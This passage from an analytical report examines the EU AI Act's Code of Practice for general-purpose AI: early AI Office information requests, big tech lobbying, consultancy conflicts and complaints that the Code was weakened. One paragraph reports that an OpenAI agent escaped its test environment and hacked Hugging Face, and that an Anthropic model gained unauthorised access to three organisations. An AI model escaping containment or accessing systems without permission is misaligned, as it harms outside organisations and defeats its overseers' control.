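The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

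Virkkunen mentioned no questions about boards or internal audit, so the early requests covered much the same subjects as the industry's objections to the drafts: outside evaluation, security and copyright. A company's answers may still show something about its internal governance, because it can hardly describe how it responds to safety recommendations without saying who decides.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately tell Euractiv whether it was one of them. The Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. These criteria fit the Commission's warning that companies that share less information with it will receive more requests. But a company can cooperate without signing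 the Code, so the criteria do not show that the Commission chose any company because it had refused to sign.

Signing did not protect companies from scrutiny. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

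Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September, however, that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen reported.

The AI Office has limited means to back this up. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is not at the level he would like. Checking a non-signatory's own arrangements takes more work than checking a signatory against the code, which both sides know. If the AI Office lacks the staff to do this thoroughly, companies such as Meta may face lighter demands than the Commission has warned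 of, which would make CCIA's claim that signatories are worse off more plausible.

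## What Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported about the lobbying

While trade bodies complained that the Code went too far, two campaign groups argued that companies had already weakened it. Corporate Europe Observatory works to expose and challenge corporations' and their lobby groups' privileged access to EU policymaking. LobbyControl, a German non-profit, campaigns for transparency and stricter limits on lobbying. They published a joint investigation on 30 April 2025, after the third draft but before the final text.

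The groups interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and compared companies' lobbying papers with successive drafts of the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta, in a confidential paper in early 2025, called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft sent member states papers with a similar message. The groups concluded that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to obtain a much weaker Code.

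### Who could talk to the drafters

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Just over 30 organisations were on the reported list of invitees. Fifteen were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral AI and Finland's SiloAI were also on the list.

About 350 other organisations, among them rights groups, small businesses and universities, could attend only the working group meetings and plenaries. They could not unmute themselves or write comments there. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling platform, where other participants could vote for the questions they liked. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Insiders said the Office sometimes avoided controversial questions. They also said these organisations never received minutes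 of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

Civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list of participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up to find allies. Her organisation published a complaint, *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), on the day the investigation appeared.

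Google, by contrast, told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, and its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Providers did make up fewer than one in ten of the participating organisations. But the chairs were independent experts chosen by the AI Office, and providers met them in workshops that were closed to everyone else.

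Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The European Commission counts over 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, but does not separate the provider workshops from the rest.

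The Commission could have defended the process better by citing Article 56 of the Act, which allowed the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". Industry self-regulation is central to the Act's design, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the two groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society without having to and gave providers direct access in return. Some civil society participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

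### The changes the groups attributed to lobbying

The groups' main example is large-scale illegal discrimination, which providers had to treat as a systemic risk under the first two drafts. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make this optional. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration", so a provider had to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

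Corporate Europe Observatory took the identical wording as a sign that two competitors had coordinated their positions in detail. They probably had, since the joint paper that Google filed in Germany presented the views of several providers. This is evidence of how the companies lobbied, but it doesn't show that they persuaded the drafters.

On copyright, the second draft required due diligence on datasets acquired from others, while the third called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The drafters also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a call for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The employers' federation BusinessEurope had told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI that copyright would determine whether the Code succeeded or failed. A non-profit representative who followed the drafting said industry had also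 resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

The investigation does not cover the rules on boards and executives, although the drafters rewrote them in the same draft. The insiders' accounts therefore fit the companies' own papers, which contain little about internal governance.

### The complaint about the consultancies

The AI Office hired three contractors to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to companies the Code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French firms adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself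 as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. Corporate members of CEPS, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities.

How much these ties matter depends on what the contractors did. Insiders said the contractors handled communications, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written submissions. Whoever summarises hundreds of submissions can influence which arguments the drafters notice, but the groups gave no example of a slanted summary. Wavestone declined to describe the consortium's tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not reply.

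Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the groups that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He thought the arrangement was "not illegal" but might be problematic from a democratic point of view.

In June 2025 the groups took their case to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about EU institutions. According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because both had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender conditions excluded bidders with conflicting interests that could harm the work. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had also warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

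Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions when they announced the complaint. There appears to be no public reply to the complaint and no published decision on it. According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, Anjinho listed three open inquiries about AI in spring 2026. None of them concerned the consultancies. One came from Corporate Europe Observatory, but it was about how the Commission ensures transparency in the writing of AI standards.

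### Complaints that the Code asked too little

Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also objected to the third draft. In March 2025, seven current and former members of the European Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the negotiations, wrote to Henna Virkkunen. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret the law in this way. CCIA had used the word "undemocratic" three months earlier about a draft it considered too strict.

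The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with which risks its provider must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether the Act classifies it as carrying systemic risk. Once a model is classified this way, they wrote, its provider must assess every systemic risk, and the Act defines systemic risk to include negative effects on fundamental rights.

They left out the start of that definition, which limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Weaker models can discriminate too, so the drafters could reasonably doubt that discrimination qualifies. But Recital 110 gives the negotiators some support, because it lists discriminatory content and harm to democratic processes among the possible systemic risks.

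Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on internal governance, told Fortune (2025) that the letter was strongly worded on the law's scope and that the drafters looked forward to further discussion. The Commission said it would reply in due course. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, met the drafting experts on the day he and the others sent the letter, and was hopeful afterwards that they would reverse the changes.

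Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19, raised similar objections in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They added that child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent had also become optional risks. They also pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had selected. A company that left discrimination off its list could pass an independent assessment that never tested for it.

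The same signatories disputed the reasons given for the change. The drafters had wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Another argument was that such harms arise mainly in finished products, and Microsoft had said the same about manipulation. The signatories answered that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, regardless of the duties of companies that build products with it. According to Eunews, Reporters Without Borders had already left the process because it found nothing concrete in the Code to protect access to reliable information.

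A second protest from Parliament came just before publication. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that five members, including Benifei and Axel Voss, objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas" such as public transparency. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they asked how the Commission could justify not consulting Parliament on the final draft when most providers had "reportedly" received its full text.

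Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) had published the same allegation on 30 June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the code. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which had signed the civil society letter. They gave no source, so the claim remains an allegation, though several well-placed people made it.

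The European Commission (2025) defended the process in a letter to the French Senate that August, writing that independent experts had drafted the Code as a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders and that all member states had been closely involved. It did not say whether providers had seen the final draft early.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member who signed both protests, later found a narrower discrepancy. The Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption, but the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission told him it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. He complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. If he is right, the Code requires less than the Act on this point,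 whereas industry complained that it requires more.

### Whether the lobbying changed the text

The provider workshops gave companies a chance to persuade the chairs. Companies could explain their objections in person and answer questions, which nobody else could do until late in the process. But the drafters also had practical reasons to consult the firms that would have to apply the rules. Without the minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether the chairs were collecting technical information or negotiating over the text.

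A match between a demand and a later change is weak evidence of influence by itself. If companies make forty requests and the drafters adopt ten of them for other reasons, a list of those ten would look like a record of successful lobbying even though the companies had no influence. The groups compared the drafts with papers from a few companies. The drafters had hundreds of submissions on the second draft alone, and other participants may have asked for the same changes.

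The companies also lost on important points. The final Code kept provisions on external assessment, harmful manipulation and boards, which providers had opposed. Calls for a delay also failed. Regnier said in July 2025 that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025).

The US government also lobbied against the Code. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the Code as drafted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The US wanted a pause in applying the Act, or at least a less prescriptive Code with better protection for trade secrets, according to Bertuzzi's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* (2025). These requests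 closely resembled industry's, so the effects of the two on the final text are hard to separate. However, the letter cannot have caused the changes to discrimination and copyright, because the drafters had made those in March.

The Commission had also begun to promise less red tape and more competitiveness, which put the Code in a difficult political position, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). In February, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". Lobbying may have contributed to this change in priorities, but the Commission was also responding to wider worries about Europe's economy.

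The handling of discrimination best supports the groups' claim. The drafters had twice treated it as a compulsory risk. Companies asked them to change this, and although civil society and the Act's own negotiators publicly opposed the change, the final text left discrimination off the compulsory list. The drafters may have removed it because they read the definition of systemic risk narrowly, but the companies had at least given them a reason to revisit it.

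Companies could also influence the Code without private meetings, by threatening not to sign it. The Code was voluntary, so it needed signatures. Kroet reported that Meta's Joel Kaplan had said in February, five months before the final text, that the company would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big providers, so the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argued that officials who measured success by signatures had allowed companies to use refusal as a threat. This threat was limited because the Commission could have made the Code generally valid without the companies' consent.

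This would explain why companies won some points and lost others, since the drafters had to offer enough to attract signatures without abandoning the Act. According to Andrews, Benifei said after publication that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He also said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. When Virkkunen invited providers to sign, she called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".
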